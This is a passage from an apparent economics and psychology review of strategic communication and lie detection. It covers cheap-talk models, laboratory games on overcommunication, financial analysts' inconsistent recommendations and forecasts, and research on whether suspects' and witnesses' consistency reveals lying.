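A perfect detector also works, but one that is almost perfect may not, because some senders lie in order to get caught. Suppose b = 0.1, p = 0.99 and the receiver chooses 1 after catching a false claim of 0.19. A sender in state 0.9 wants the receiver to choose exactly 1, so it claims 0.19 and is nearly certain to be caught and get 1. If the receiver chose 0 instead, a sender in state 0 would claim 0.19, because being caught would leave it no worse off than telling the truth. Every other response gives some sender a similar opportunity.

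Vague claims solve this problem. Suppose a sender in state 0.19 says "between 0.19 and 0.95", and the receiver acts on the lower figure unless she detects a lie. A sender in state 0.9 that copies this claim is telling the truth, so the receiver detects no lie and chooses 0.19. Such claims make full revelation possible at every p above the lower limit. An overseer who insisted on precise answers would lose this advantage.

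In these fully revealing equilibria, as in Jehiel's equilibria without randomising, the threat of exposure constrains the sender and no lie is ever detected. A detected lie would be evidence of the sender's preferences, because the detector never accuses an honest sender. A detector based on contradictions would accuse some honest senders, and Balbuzanov's results don't account for such false alarms.

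If checking costs the receiver something, she won't check every claim. In the receiver's best equilibrium in *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection*, senders in high states make precise, true claims. Senders in low states falsely make the same claims, so the receiver checks precise claims at random. Senders in intermediate states make a vague claim that she never checks.

Better detection can also lead to more lying. Ederer and Min (2022) find this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* for a sender who commits to a reporting rule in advance. In the earlier shop example, where a third of the machines are good, a seller who could commit to a rule praised all the good ones and half of the bad ones, which left the customer just willing to buy. If she detects a quarter of false claims, he can praise two thirds of the bad machines, because the lies she detects no longer make her doubt the rest of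 his praise. If she detects half, he can praise them all. Half the machines she buys are bad in all three cases, even though she catches more lies.

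## Laboratory games with human senders and receivers

In these models, senders work out exactly how receivers will respond, and receivers know exactly how senders behave. In laboratory games, students play the sender or the receiver for money, and on average the senders are more truthful and the receivers more trusting than they would be in equilibrium.

### How the experimenter can separate the causes

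In a session, 20 students might sit at separate computers. The computer draws a state and shows it only to the sender. The sender picks a message from a list, and the receiver sees it and picks an action. Both then earn points according to a table they have already seen. The computer usually then gives everyone a new, anonymous partner, which makes it hard to build a reputation. At the end, the students exchange their points for cash.

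The receiver sees only the message, while the experimenter also sees the state, the bias and every other message the sender sent. She can compare messages across states, across biases, and between rounds in which nothing changed. She also sets the incentives, so unlike the shop's manager, she never has to guess them.

The experimenter sets how much money a lie earns, but she doesn't know whether the sender minds lying or what he expects the receiver to do. Most of the disagreement about these experiments concerns those two unknowns.

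### Too much truth and too much trust

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, use a small version of the economic adviser's game. The state θ is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver chooses an action a, a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earns 110 − 10|θ − a|^1.4 points and the sender earns 110 − 10|θ + b − a|^1.4, so the sender again wants the action to exceed the state by the bias b, which took four values.

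| Bias | What the sender reveals in the most informative equilibrium | Correlation between state and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact state | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | whether the state is at most 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | whether the state is 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 |

As the theory predicts, messages followed the state less closely as the bias rose, and receivers relied on them less. But even with a bias of 4, where only babbling is an equilibrium, messages still varied with the state and receivers' actions varied with the messages. Senders conveyed more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, which is called overcommunication.

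Consider the message "5" at that bias. Under babbling, each state would account for a fifth of these messages.

| True state | Share of "5" messages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.75% |
| 3 | 16.25% |
| 5 | 28.75% |
| 7 | 6.25% |
| 9 | 5.00% |

The message "5" was informative, but the average state when senders sent it was 3.25. A receiver who knew these frequencies would do best to choose 3, which earns about 80 points on average, compared with about 70 for taking the message literally and choosing 5.

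Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players moved towards equilibrium, even in a session of 31 rounds. Giving senders only a noisy signal of the state made no noticeable difference, so receivers weren't just deferring to someone who knew the state. Average payoffs were still close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Some pairs earned more than in equilibrium because a truthful sender met a trusting receiver, but mismatched pairs earned less, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

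Other experiments find the same thing. According to a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), the first direct test was by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), who also found that senders reveal less information as their interests diverge from the receivers'. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers didn't. In theory, talk should have made no difference, but buyers believed exaggerated claims and often paid more than the asset was worth. This led to more trades, largely at the buyers' expense. Overcommunication can also benefit both sides. When Valley and colleagues let buyers and sellers talk before bargaining, the two sides together gained more than any equilibrium allows.

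### Limited reasoning, dislike of lying and random error

Level-k reasoning is the idea that people think only a few steps ahead. In Cai and Wang's version, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so he names the action he wants. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts the bias. A level-2 sender expects the subtraction and exaggerates further. With a bias of 4, this gives definite predictions:

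| True state | Level-0 sender | Level-1 sender | Level-2 sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only two senders in the table say "5": a level-0 sender in state 5 and a level-1 sender in state 1. Those two states account for 72.5% of the "5" messages that Cai and Wang observed, against 40% if messages were unrelated to the state. The other 27.5% need another explanation, such as mistakes. (Senders could also choose a set of numbers, and Blume, Lai and Lim report that the receiver then saw one number drawn at random from it.)

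Level-k reasoning also explains why the most common message was "9". The reasoning starts from the literal meaning of the words, and each further step exaggerates a little more, so senders favour the top of the scale. Under babbling, they could just as well favour "3" or pick numbers at random.

Senders who dislike lying would show a different pattern. They would overstate by less than would earn them the most money, as in Kartik's model of lying costs. They would also choose evasive but true statements over false ones where they could, and tell the truth even when there was nobody to influence.

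Random error is the remaining explanation. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about one another but don't always choose their best option, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. This model doesn't tie a message to its literal meaning.

Cai and Wang assigned subjects to a level of strategic reasoning if their choices matched that level's predictions more than 60% of the time. About 75% of subjects met this standard, and few of them were at level 0. This mix of levels, with some noise added, reproduced the data quite well. A quantal response equilibrium did too, so the messages alone couldn't show why people overcommunicate.

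### What gaze and pupils add to the message

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) recorded where senders looked and how wide their pupils were during a similar game, with states and messages from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Blume, Lai and Lim report that senders again overcommunicated and that their choices fitted the levels.

To work out an equilibrium, a sender has to consider what he would say in every state, because the receiver's response depends on all of those messages. The recordings show that senders spent too much of their time on the payoffs for the state that had occurred, as one would expect of someone who starts from the truth and reasons a step or two from there.

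The bigger the lie, the more senders' pupils widened just before and after they sent the message. Pupil size could therefore give an overseer information that the message lacks. With a bias of 2, a "5" could come from an honest sender in state 5 or an exaggerating one in state 3. If pupil size depends on the gap between the message and the state, it helps the overseer tell the two apart, and senders can't control it as easily as they can their words.

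It is much weaker evidence of why the sender lied. Blume, Lai and Lim mention guilt and the mental effort of deception as possible explanations for the widening. Guilt would support the idea that senders dislike lying, while mental effort would fit limited reasoning.

### Experiments that distinguish the explanations

People dislike lying, at least somewhat. Subjects in an experiment by Gneezy (2005) were less willing to take money at another person's expense when they had to lie to do it than when they could get the same division of money without lying. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters gave informed players a reason to hide whether the state was intermediate or high. When only precise messages were available, players in the intermediate state often falsely said "high". When vague messages were also available, they used those instead. Players in the other states sent precise messages,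 so a vague message was a sign of the intermediate state, but their partners didn't draw that inference.

It is harder to show that this dislike explains overcommunication. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tests whether it does in an experiment with 240 students. In its main game, the state is blue or green with equal probability, and the sender can say "blue", "green" or "either". Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

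| Receiver's action | Payoffs if the state is blue | Payoffs if the state is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

In equilibrium, the receiver always chooses Z. If the receiver believed the messages "blue" and "green", a sender who saw green would say "blue" to get 30 instead of 10.

Suppose a sender sees blue and says "blue". He may be honest on principle, or he may want the 80 and expect the receiver to believe him. The message and the state are the same in both cases, so they don't reveal his motive. Lafky and colleagues therefore put 160 of the students in teams of two. Before choosing, each student wrote to their teammate about what the other side would do and how the team should play. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random to count for both, which gave each student a reason to explain their real thinking.

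Most truthful messages were the sender's best choice given what he expected the receiver to do. This alone doesn't show whether senders told the truth for money or out of honesty, since a sender who sees blue and expects to be believed would send the same message for either reason. The same students also rolled two dice on the computer and were asked to report the lower number, earning 10 points for each pip they claimed. An honest reporter would average about 25 points, but anyone could claim 60. There was no receiver to outguess, so honesty in this task cost money and suggests a real preference for truth. However, students' honesty in the dice task did little to predict who told the truth in the game.

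Lafky and colleagues also tested whether senders were acting out of kindness. They told players whether the current round would count towards the other side's pay, and found no evidence that this affected what senders said. The dice and kindness results held when the remaining 80 students played alone.

Other studies also favour limited reasoning. Kawagoe and Takizawa found that it explained behaviour in three simple games better than quantal response equilibrium did. Wood estimated the effects of honesty and limited reasoning together and found that both mattered, but limited reasoning mattered more. In Hsieh and Wang (2016), *Cheap Talk Games*, Taiwanese subjects overcommunicated in the game that Wang, Spezio and Camerer had used, but came closer to equilibrium in a version with three states instead of five. This difference favours limited reasoning over a dislike of lying, because a simpler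 game is easier to think through, but there is no obvious reason why it should make lying less unpleasant.

A sender's reason for telling the truth matters to an overseer because it affects how long the truthfulness will last. A sender who tells the truth because he expects to be believed may stop when he learns the receiver is sceptical. One who dislikes lying has a reason to continue, at least until a lie becomes profitable enough to outweigh that dislike.

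### Whether experience makes communication worse

Overcommunication sometimes persists with practice, which suggests that inexperience isn't its only cause. In a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, senders in one state wanted the receiver to identify them, and senders in another state wanted to be mistaken for them. No equilibrium let the first group get the action they wanted most, but after 35 rounds they were still getting it every time. The second group often imitated them, but not often enough to make receivers stop believing the message.

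In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences reported on the same state at the same time. Both consistently exaggerated, and receivers at first did well by averaging the two messages. As the players gained experience, exaggeration grew from round to round and communication broke down. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, a level-k model and a model of learning from experience both predicted much more exaggeration than occurred.

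Practice helps senders and receivers communicate when they want the same thing. In a 1998 experiment with two meaningless messages, "A" and "B", players initially matched action to state 48% of the time, no better than chance. They could see which messages other senders had used in each state in past rounds, and by the twentieth round they succeeded 95% of the time. Players without this information improved much less.

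Farrell and Gibbons's predictions about senders with two audiences also mostly held in experiments. Battaglini and Makarov found that speaking in public could make senders honest with receivers they would have misled in private, and that adding a second receiver could also make honest senders dishonest, as predicted. Players were at first more truthful and trusting than predicted, but learning tended to correct this.

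Overcommunication may be one reason lost and garbled messages have been tested less. In a game like the one with the pigeon, noise can't improve communication much if people already reveal more than they would in equilibrium. As of 2017, Blume, Lai and Lim knew of no experiment that directly tested whether an unreliable channel improves communication.

### Advice from experts with known and hidden biases

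Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, turned their salesperson example into an experiment with 80 business students. An expert knows which of two projects, A or B, is worth $10 to a client and which is worth nothing. The client also has an outside option worth between $0 and $10, and only she knows its value. If she takes it, the expert earns nothing.

An unbiased expert earns $8 whichever project the client picks, and a biased one earns $10 for A and $5 for B. In the hidden version, the client knows only that the two kinds of expert are equally likely. The table covers the last five of ten rounds. A false recommendation of A is one made when B is better, and the table reports these as a share of all cases where B is better.

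| Expert | False recommendations of A | False recommendations of B | Clients accept A | Clients accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unbiased, known | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| biased, known | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| biased, hidden | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| unbiased, hidden | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

In the last row, unbiased experts falsely recommended B half the time, even though they gained nothing directly from recommending the worse project. Clients suspected that a recommendation of A came from a biased expert, so B was easier to sell. Over the ten rounds, the experts learned to avoid A to make an immediate sale, whereas Morris's adviser avoids "high" to protect her future influence.

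Hiding the bias also made lying more profitable for biased experts. When the bias was known, recommending A earned them about $4.50 on average (0.45 × $10) and recommending B about $3.85 (0.77 × $5), a difference of $0.65. When the bias was hidden, the difference was $1.60.

Given these rates, the recommendations carried about 0.52 bits of information about which project was better when the expert was known to be unbiased, 0.18 bits when the bias was known, and 0.07 bits when it was hidden. In the hidden version, they carried more information about the expert's bias, about 0.10 bits, than about the projects. A client who heard "A" could raise the probability that the expert was biased from 50% to 69%.

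Chung and Harbaugh show that if experts cared only about money and their bias were known, they would always recommend A and clients would learn nothing. If such experts' bias were hidden, there is an equilibrium in which biased experts always recommend A and unbiased ones always recommend B. The recommendation then reveals whether the expert is biased but gives no information about which project is better. The experts in the experiment were more truthful than this, which Chung and Harbaugh attribute to a dislike of lying that varies from person to person. When lying paid, 7 of the 40 experts lied at least 80% of the time and 8 lied less than 20% of the time.

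Clients accepted some recommendations too rarely and others too often. Given how often experts lied, clients should have accepted 68% of recommendations of A from experts with a known bias, but they accepted only 45%. When the bias was hidden, they should have accepted about 66% of recommendations of B, but they accepted 72%. They may not have realised that hiding the bias gives unbiased experts a reason to lie, though the difference between 66% and 72% is small and the experiment had only four independent sessions.

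All the sessions also ran the treatments in the same order, so biased experts may have lied more in the hidden version partly because they had already practised. In an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers lied less when their bias was undisclosed, perhaps because disclosure made them feel free to exaggerate. The benefit of disclosure may therefore depend on the setting.

### Messages that senders can't falsify

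In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) vary whether senders can lie and whether they can commit to a reporting rule. The computer draws a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue balls. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. This is the same problem as in the shop example, where a third of the machines are good.

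The sender first announces a plan for what to say for each colour the ball could be. He then sees the ball and can secretly change the plan. The receiver knows the chance that the message will follow the original plan, which is 20%, 80% or 100%. With unverifiable messages, the sender can say "red", "blue" or nothing, whatever the colour. With verifiable messages, he must tell the truth or say nothing.

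The table gives the correlation between the ball and the guess. The figures come from slides that Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017 and may differ slightly from those in the final paper.

| Chance that the original plan applies | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
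| 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Commitment should make verifiable messages less informative and unverifiable ones more informative, because a sender whose messages can't be verified can promise not to lie too often. When messages are verifiable and there is no commitment, the receiver takes silence as a sign of bad news, so the sender has to prove good news. With full commitment, the sender can promise to say nothing about red balls and reveal only half of the blue ones. Silence then means a 50% chance of red, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red.

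Both effects appeared, but they were weaker than predicted. At full commitment, the correlation was three times as high when messages were verifiable, although the theory predicts no difference because the sender's best plan produces the same guesses either way. A rule against false statements therefore helped receivers more than the theory implies.

The results with unverifiable messages are also evidence that lying aversion is not the whole explanation. Senders who disliked lying would reveal too much, but these senders revealed too little when they could fully commit. They said "red" for 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones, so across all senders a "red" message meant only a 46% chance of a red ball, which gave receivers little reason to guess red.

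Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders are "commitment blind": they plan as if they couldn't commit. Such a sender always says "red" when he can lie, which tells the receiver nothing, and always proves that a red ball is red when he can't lie. He therefore reveals too little in the first case and too much in the second. Simulations of such senders accounted for a considerable part of the gap.

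With verifiable messages and little commitment, senders revealed slightly less than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues note that this is common in disclosure experiments. Jin and colleagues, for example, found that receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so senders with bad news could withhold it without losing out. The unravelling argument depends on receivers assuming the worst when a sender is silent, which many people don't do.

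### Students, small stakes and assigned preferences

Chung and Harbaugh's experts earned $22.02 on average for 90 minutes, plus $5 for showing up. Only one round in ten counted for pay, so an expert with a known bias gained about 6.5 cents on average by falsely recommending A. Experts who turned this down may dislike lying, but the experiment can't show whether that dislike would outweigh a real commission, such as a mortgage broker's.

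The subjects were mostly university students who had just learned the rules. How many steps ahead people think probably depends on practice, and professionals such as stock analysts have had years of it. The estimated mix of levels may therefore not carry over to professionals, who may exaggerate more and expect more exaggeration from others.

Assigning preferences lets the experimenter measure the effect of bias, but it removes much of an overseer's problem. Even when Chung and Harbaugh hid the bias, clients knew there were only two possibilities, and knew what each one paid and how likely it was. A real client may not have thought of the brother-in-law at all. The experts also had no history with the projects and no beliefs about them beyond what the computer showed, so they had no chance to persuade themselves that the better-paid option really was better.

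A laboratory game may also make lying more acceptable, because the experimenter explicitly allows false statements. Lafky and colleagues therefore put the dice task last, in case it gave students the impression that lying was the goal. Most of these games also restrict senders to a few prepared messages and pair them with strangers, so they provide little evidence about how people hide a bias in their own words or from someone they will meet again.

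## Inconsistent statements by financial analysts, suspects and witnesses

Stock analysts write their own reports, follow the same companies for years and have incentives that outsiders only partly see. Each analyst also makes two kinds of statement about a company, so an investor can compare them.

### Two statements about one company

An analyst at a brokerage or investment bank publishes a recommendation on a company's shares, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and a forecast of its earnings per share. Recommendations tend to be too favourable, especially from affiliated analysts, whose banks have underwritten (helped to sell) the company's shares. Investors can't tell from the recommendation alone whether an affiliated analyst believes it. He may be inflating it to please the company's managers, win business for the bank or get investors to buy, or he may sincerely think too well of the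 company, perhaps because banks prefer to finance companies their analysts already like.

*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) distinguishes sincere optimism from strategic distortion by comparing each recommendation with the same analyst's earnings forecast. A sincerely optimistic analyst should be optimistic in both, while one who distorts strategically has reasons to push the recommendation up and the forecast down.

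Small investors take analysts' recommendations at face value, while large investors discount them, so an inflated recommendation brings in small buyers without misleading large clients much. Small investors also tend to buy after any new forecast, good or bad, so analysts gain nothing from them by inflating a forecast. Managers of the company being rated like a high recommendation too, but shortly before they announce results they want a low forecast that they can beat.

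A simplified version of the test shows what it can detect. Let x be an analyst's sincere optimism about a company and s the amount by which he inflates his recommendation. His recommendation then has optimism x + s. Suppose he lowers his forecast by t for every unit of inflation, so that the forecast has optimism x − ts. If x and s are unrelated across analysts, the covariance between the two statements is

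Var(x) − t Var(s)

The covariance is negative only if strategic inflation varies enough across analysts. With t = ½, it has to vary more than twice as much as sincere optimism. If every analyst inflated recommendations by the same amount, the covariance would be positive even though all of them were distorting. A positive correlation therefore proves little, while Malmendier and Shanthikumar treat a negative one as unambiguous evidence that analysts are strategic.

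### What the analysts' records show

Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2009 draft uses recommendations and forecasts for 2,514 securities between February 1994 and December 2002. Affiliated analysts gave more favourable recommendations than unaffiliated ones but made lower earnings forecasts. Within the affiliated group, the analysts with the most favourable recommendations also made the most pessimistic forecasts. Among unaffiliated analysts, more favourable recommendations went with slightly more optimistic forecasts, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

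The timing of the low forecasts supports the same conclusion. Affiliated analysts were more likely than others to forecast too low in their last forecast before an earnings announcement, when a low forecast helps the managers most.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also used the gap between the two statements to score individual analysts. Depending on the measure, between 44% and 76% of unaffiliated analysts showed strong strategic distortion, a range wide enough to suggest caution. The gaps persisted, and an analyst who had distorted strategically before was likely to do so again. Chance will often produce a gap between two noisy scores, but it wouldn't produce this persistence. The published version also concludes that strategic distortion is common, and relates it to signs of misaligned incentives.

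The practice seems to help analysts' careers. Xing and Li (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, find that analysts who combine high recommendations with low forecasts are somewhat less accurate on the companies concerned, but that having done so in the previous year helps them stay at the same firm or avoid a demotion.

Some analysts contradict their public statements in private. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, cites Henry Blodget, a star analyst who publicly rated the internet company Excite@Home a long-term buy while describing its shares in an email as "such a piece of crap". Blodget was fined $4 million and barred from the industry for life. Such a contradiction is stronger evidence of motive than a low forecast, because both statements answer the same question. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy"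 While Whispering "Sell"?*, examine the same conflict between an analyst's public ratings and what he privately tells fund managers he knows. Investors can rarely read such emails, whereas recommendations and forecasts are both on record.

### Selection and other confounds

Analysts choose to cover companies they like, and a bank may win a company's business because its analyst was the most enthusiastic of several. That analyst is probably too enthusiastic, for the same reason that the highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated the item's value. Such selection can explain why affiliated analysts give higher recommendations, but it can't easily explain why they make lower forecasts, since enthusiasm should raise both.

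Unlike an earnings forecast, a recommendation also depends on the share price. An analyst may expect poor earnings this year and still recommend the shares because they are cheap or because he expects growth later. This could produce a negative correlation even if analysts weren't being strategic, so the evidence is slightly less clear than Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest. One of their measures partly addresses this by using the recommendation implied by an analyst's own annual and long-term growth forecasts. The comparison between groups also helps, because recommending shares for being cheap would have to be much more common among affiliated analysts to explain the difference.

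Unaffiliated analysts may not be neutral either, because their employers may earn commissions when clients trade. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy concluded that the wish to generate trades, rather than underwriting, drives analysts' optimism. Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts therefore measures the effect of underwriting ties, but not any bias from commissions that both groups may share.

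### How investors discount good news

Blanes i Vidal studies how the market reacts to earnings forecasts when investors don't know whether an analyst is honest or biased upwards. In his model, as in Morgan and Stocken's, good news is harder to believe than bad news. The investor's response rises with the forecast, but by less and less, until it stops rising. Her response is weaker the more she suspects the analyst of bias.

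A large database of forecasts fits this description. The table compares forecasts 10 cents above and below the consensus, the market's existing expectation.

| Forecast | Actual earnings, on average | Share price that day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents above consensus | 2 cents above | +0.15% |
| 10 cents below consensus | 13 cents below | −0.7% |

Investors reacted almost five times as strongly to the bad news, but the bad news was also more accurate, so they weren't necessarily overreacting. For each cent per share of the earnings surprise that followed, the price had moved about 0.08% on good news and 0.05% on bad. These are rough averages, but they suggest that investors discounted optimistic forecasts by about as much as the forecasts' inaccuracy warranted, or slightly less.

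The price response also depended on the analyst's record. When an analyst whose past forecasts had mostly been too high announced good news of 10 cents, the price didn't rise. When the same news came from an analyst without such a record, it rose by 0.27%.

None of this shows why the forecasts were too high. Investors should discount forecasts from a persistently optimistic analyst as heavily as those from a deliberately misleading one with the same record, so price reactions can't be used to distinguish the two. Good news may also move prices less because the company has already publicised it.

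Forecasts are optimistic in Blanes i Vidal and pessimistic in Malmendier and Shanthikumar, and timing may explain part of the difference. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki found that annual forecasts are too high at the start of the year and too low just before the results. An analyst who lowers his forecast in the autumn may be responding to new facts, but he may also be giving managers a target they can beat.

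### Where affiliated and unaffiliated analysts differ

Wang (2009), in *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*, compares analysts at lead underwriters with other analysts. Earlier studies had usually combined "buy" and "strong buy" ratings and found that shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse. Wang separates the two ratings and finds that these analysts' recommendations did worse only in the "strong buy" category, with no significant difference in the others.

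Wang explains this with a model in which a biased analyst cares about her reputation. She reports honestly on most companies and lies only about those whose value is low enough, because honesty about them would be least profitable. Since any lie will damage her reputation, she rates these companies "strong buy", the highest rating available, rather than "hold" or "buy". Morgan and Stocken's one-round model predicts differences in every category, so the data fit Wang's model better on this point.

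Wang also predicts that underwriters' "strong buy" ratings will underperform more when a company's value is more uncertain. He finds that they do, using disagreement among analysts' forecasts to measure uncertainty. But Iskoz had also found that the underperformance was concentrated in "strong buy" ratings, and attributed it to analysts' errors of judgement. Ratings and returns alone don't rule out that explanation. They do show investors which rating to discount, the "strong buy", since an underwriter's "buy" seems to be worth about as much as any other analyst's.

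### Suspects who stick to their story

Guilty and innocent suspects both want to seem innocent, so what a suspect wants is rarely in doubt. The investigator wants to know whether the suspect's story is true, and many people think she can find out by checking whether it stays the same. Lawyers emphasize contradictions in court, and both lay people and legal professionals regard them as a sign of lying.

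The Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed a reason why liars might be more consistent than truthful people. A liar knows he has to stay consistent, so he rehearses and repeats his story. A truthful person reconstructs the event from memory each time he describes it, so his account changes. In Jehiel's theoretical model, too, forgetful liars settle on the one story they can repeat.

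When a person gives two accounts, the second can contradict the first, omit details from it, or add new ones. Only a contradiction proves that something the person said was false, because the two statements can't both be true.

*Deception Detection Based on Repeated Interrogations* (Granhag and Strömwall, 2001) and later work by the same two psychologists studied what happens when an interrogator questions the same person more than once. In an experiment they published in 2002, participants watched a staged violent incident and then gave three interviews over 11 days. Half told the truth and half lied to protect the attackers. The researchers examined half of the statements in detail and found no direct contradictions. Liars and truth-tellers repeated and omitted details equally often, but liars added more details.

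In *Partners in crime*, Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) studied 20 pairs of people. Ten pairs had lunch together, and the other ten invented a lunch as an alibi. Interrogators questioned each person twice, without their partner. There were only three contradictions between anyone's first and second interviews, too few to analyse. This time the truth-tellers added more new details. Those in the 2002 experiment may have added less because they had a long time to prepare. Lying partners' accounts agreed with each other more closely than truth-telling partners' accounts.

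In *Deception among pairs*, Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson found that people judging pairs of suspects most often said they had relied on whether the two accounts agreed. None of the cues they used had much diagnostic value. In the lunch experiment, lying pairs agreed more closely than truthful ones, so someone who took agreement as a sign of honesty would have done worse than someone who ignored it.

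### The evidence taken together

The most recent synthesis is a preprint, *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which combines 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It expresses the difference in consistency between liars and truth-tellers as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive g here means truth-tellers were more consistent. The last column converts g into a more familiar quantity, assuming that consistency follows a bell curve in each group.

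| What the researchers compared | g | Chance that a random truth-teller is more consistent than a random liar |
|---|---|---|
| details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| one person's successive statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| a statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The second row concerns suspects who contradict their earlier statements. The data were almost ten times as likely if liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent as if they differ. This is evidence that there is no difference, not just a failure to find one. If the rates are equal, a contradiction doesn't change the probability that the suspect is lying, as in the earlier calculation.

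The difference in consistency between liars and truth-tellers within single statements is small and fragile, and comes mainly from contradictions, which are rare. The result for groups is inconclusive, perhaps partly because it varies with age. Adults who lie together often agree at least as well as truthful adults, while pairs of lying children and adolescents tend to contradict each other. Children may be less aware that their stories have to match, and worse at making them match.

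### Questions a liar hasn't prepared for

Liars who rehearse a story together can still contradict each other when asked questions they didn't prepare for. Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested this in 2009 with pairs who had either had lunch together or invented one. When an interviewer asked what they had done in the restaurant, lying pairs agreed as well as truthful ones. When the interviewer asked where they had sat in relation to the front door, or who had finished eating first, lying pairs contradicted each other significantly more. Truthful pairs could answer these questions from memory, but each liar had to guess an answer that would match the other's.

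Asking one person to answer in two formats has a similar effect, because a liar who has memorised a description has only that description to base a drawing on. In a 2011 experiment by Leins and colleagues, guilty participants stole money from a purse and claimed to have been at lunch. The interviewer asked everyone to describe the layout of the restaurant and draw it, and truth-tellers' drawings matched their words better than liars' did. In a second experiment, published in 2012, participants described a room in two interviews. Truth-tellers were again more consistent, and the difference was larger when one interview used words and the other a drawing.

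Vrij and colleagues also found in 2012 that people asked to describe a route both forwards and in reverse contradicted themselves much more when they were lying. Jehiel's model can explain all these results, since a liar can prepare for a second question only if he can predict it. However, most differences between liars and truth-tellers who faced unexpected questions were small to medium (a g of roughly 0.2 to 0.5).

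A liar who fears contradicting himself can also say that he doesn't remember. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic interviewing to detect deception*, designed repeated interviews to prevent suspects from just repeating a story. Guilty participants had committed a mock crime and claimed to have spent the time on several innocent activities, which the innocent participants had actually done. The interviewer asked about central and peripheral details of those activities. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, report that liars and truth-tellers in such interviews differ in both evasiveness and consistency. An investigator who counted only contradictions would therefore favor suspects who dodged questions.

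### Evidence the suspect doesn't know about

The largest difference in the preprint, by far, is between statements and independent evidence. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, guilty participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop. Innocent participants moved the briefcase while looking for a film, so both groups left fingerprints on it. A week later, an interviewer questioned them about the theft. When the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, liars' and truth-tellers' statements fitted it equally well, because the liars could build their stories around it. When the interviewer withheld it until the end, liars contradicted it significantly more than truth-tellers did.

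An innocent suspect has little reason to hide that he touched the briefcase, while a guilty one who doesn't know about the fingerprints would rather deny having been near it. In 2006, Hartwig and colleagues trained 41 police recruits to hold evidence back and compared them with 41 untrained recruits. The trained recruits identified liars and truth-tellers correctly 85% of the time, and the untrained recruits 56%. Later experiments suggest that revealing evidence gradually, from vague to precise, works even better. They also suggest that direct questions expose more than asking for the whole story, which lets a liar leave out the awkward part.

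Even with this comparison, an investigator needs a sensible starting belief about how likely someone is to be lying. With a g of 1.38, if she draws the line halfway between the averages for liars and truth-tellers, she will classify about 75% of each group correctly. If only 10% of the people she interviews are lying, about three quarters of those she suspects will be telling the truth.

These experiments also have a weakness that the analysts' records don't. The participants, mostly students, lied because an experimenter told them to, and the worst that could happen to them was losing a game. Real suspects may have prepared for longer, may be more frightened and have usually chosen for themselves whether to lie. It isn't obvious which way these differences would move the results, but they call for particular caution about the 85%, which comes from one experiment that relied partly on evidence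 the researchers had planted.

### Witnesses who contradict themselves

Most witnesses are trying to tell the truth, so the question is usually how much they remember correctly. A lawyer who catches a witness in a contradiction typically asks the jury to doubt the rest of the testimony. Ronald Fisher, Neil Brewer and colleagues tested that inference by interviewing people more than once about a crime they had watched and checking every detail against what had happened.

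Contradicted details were often wrong, since at most one of two incompatible versions can be right. But the number of contradictions in a witness's account only weakly predicted the accuracy of the rest of it. Fisher and Brewer attribute this to people remembering the parts of an event separately. A witness may have seen the robber's face clearly but barely noticed his shoes, so a mistake about the shoes is little reason to doubt the description of the face.

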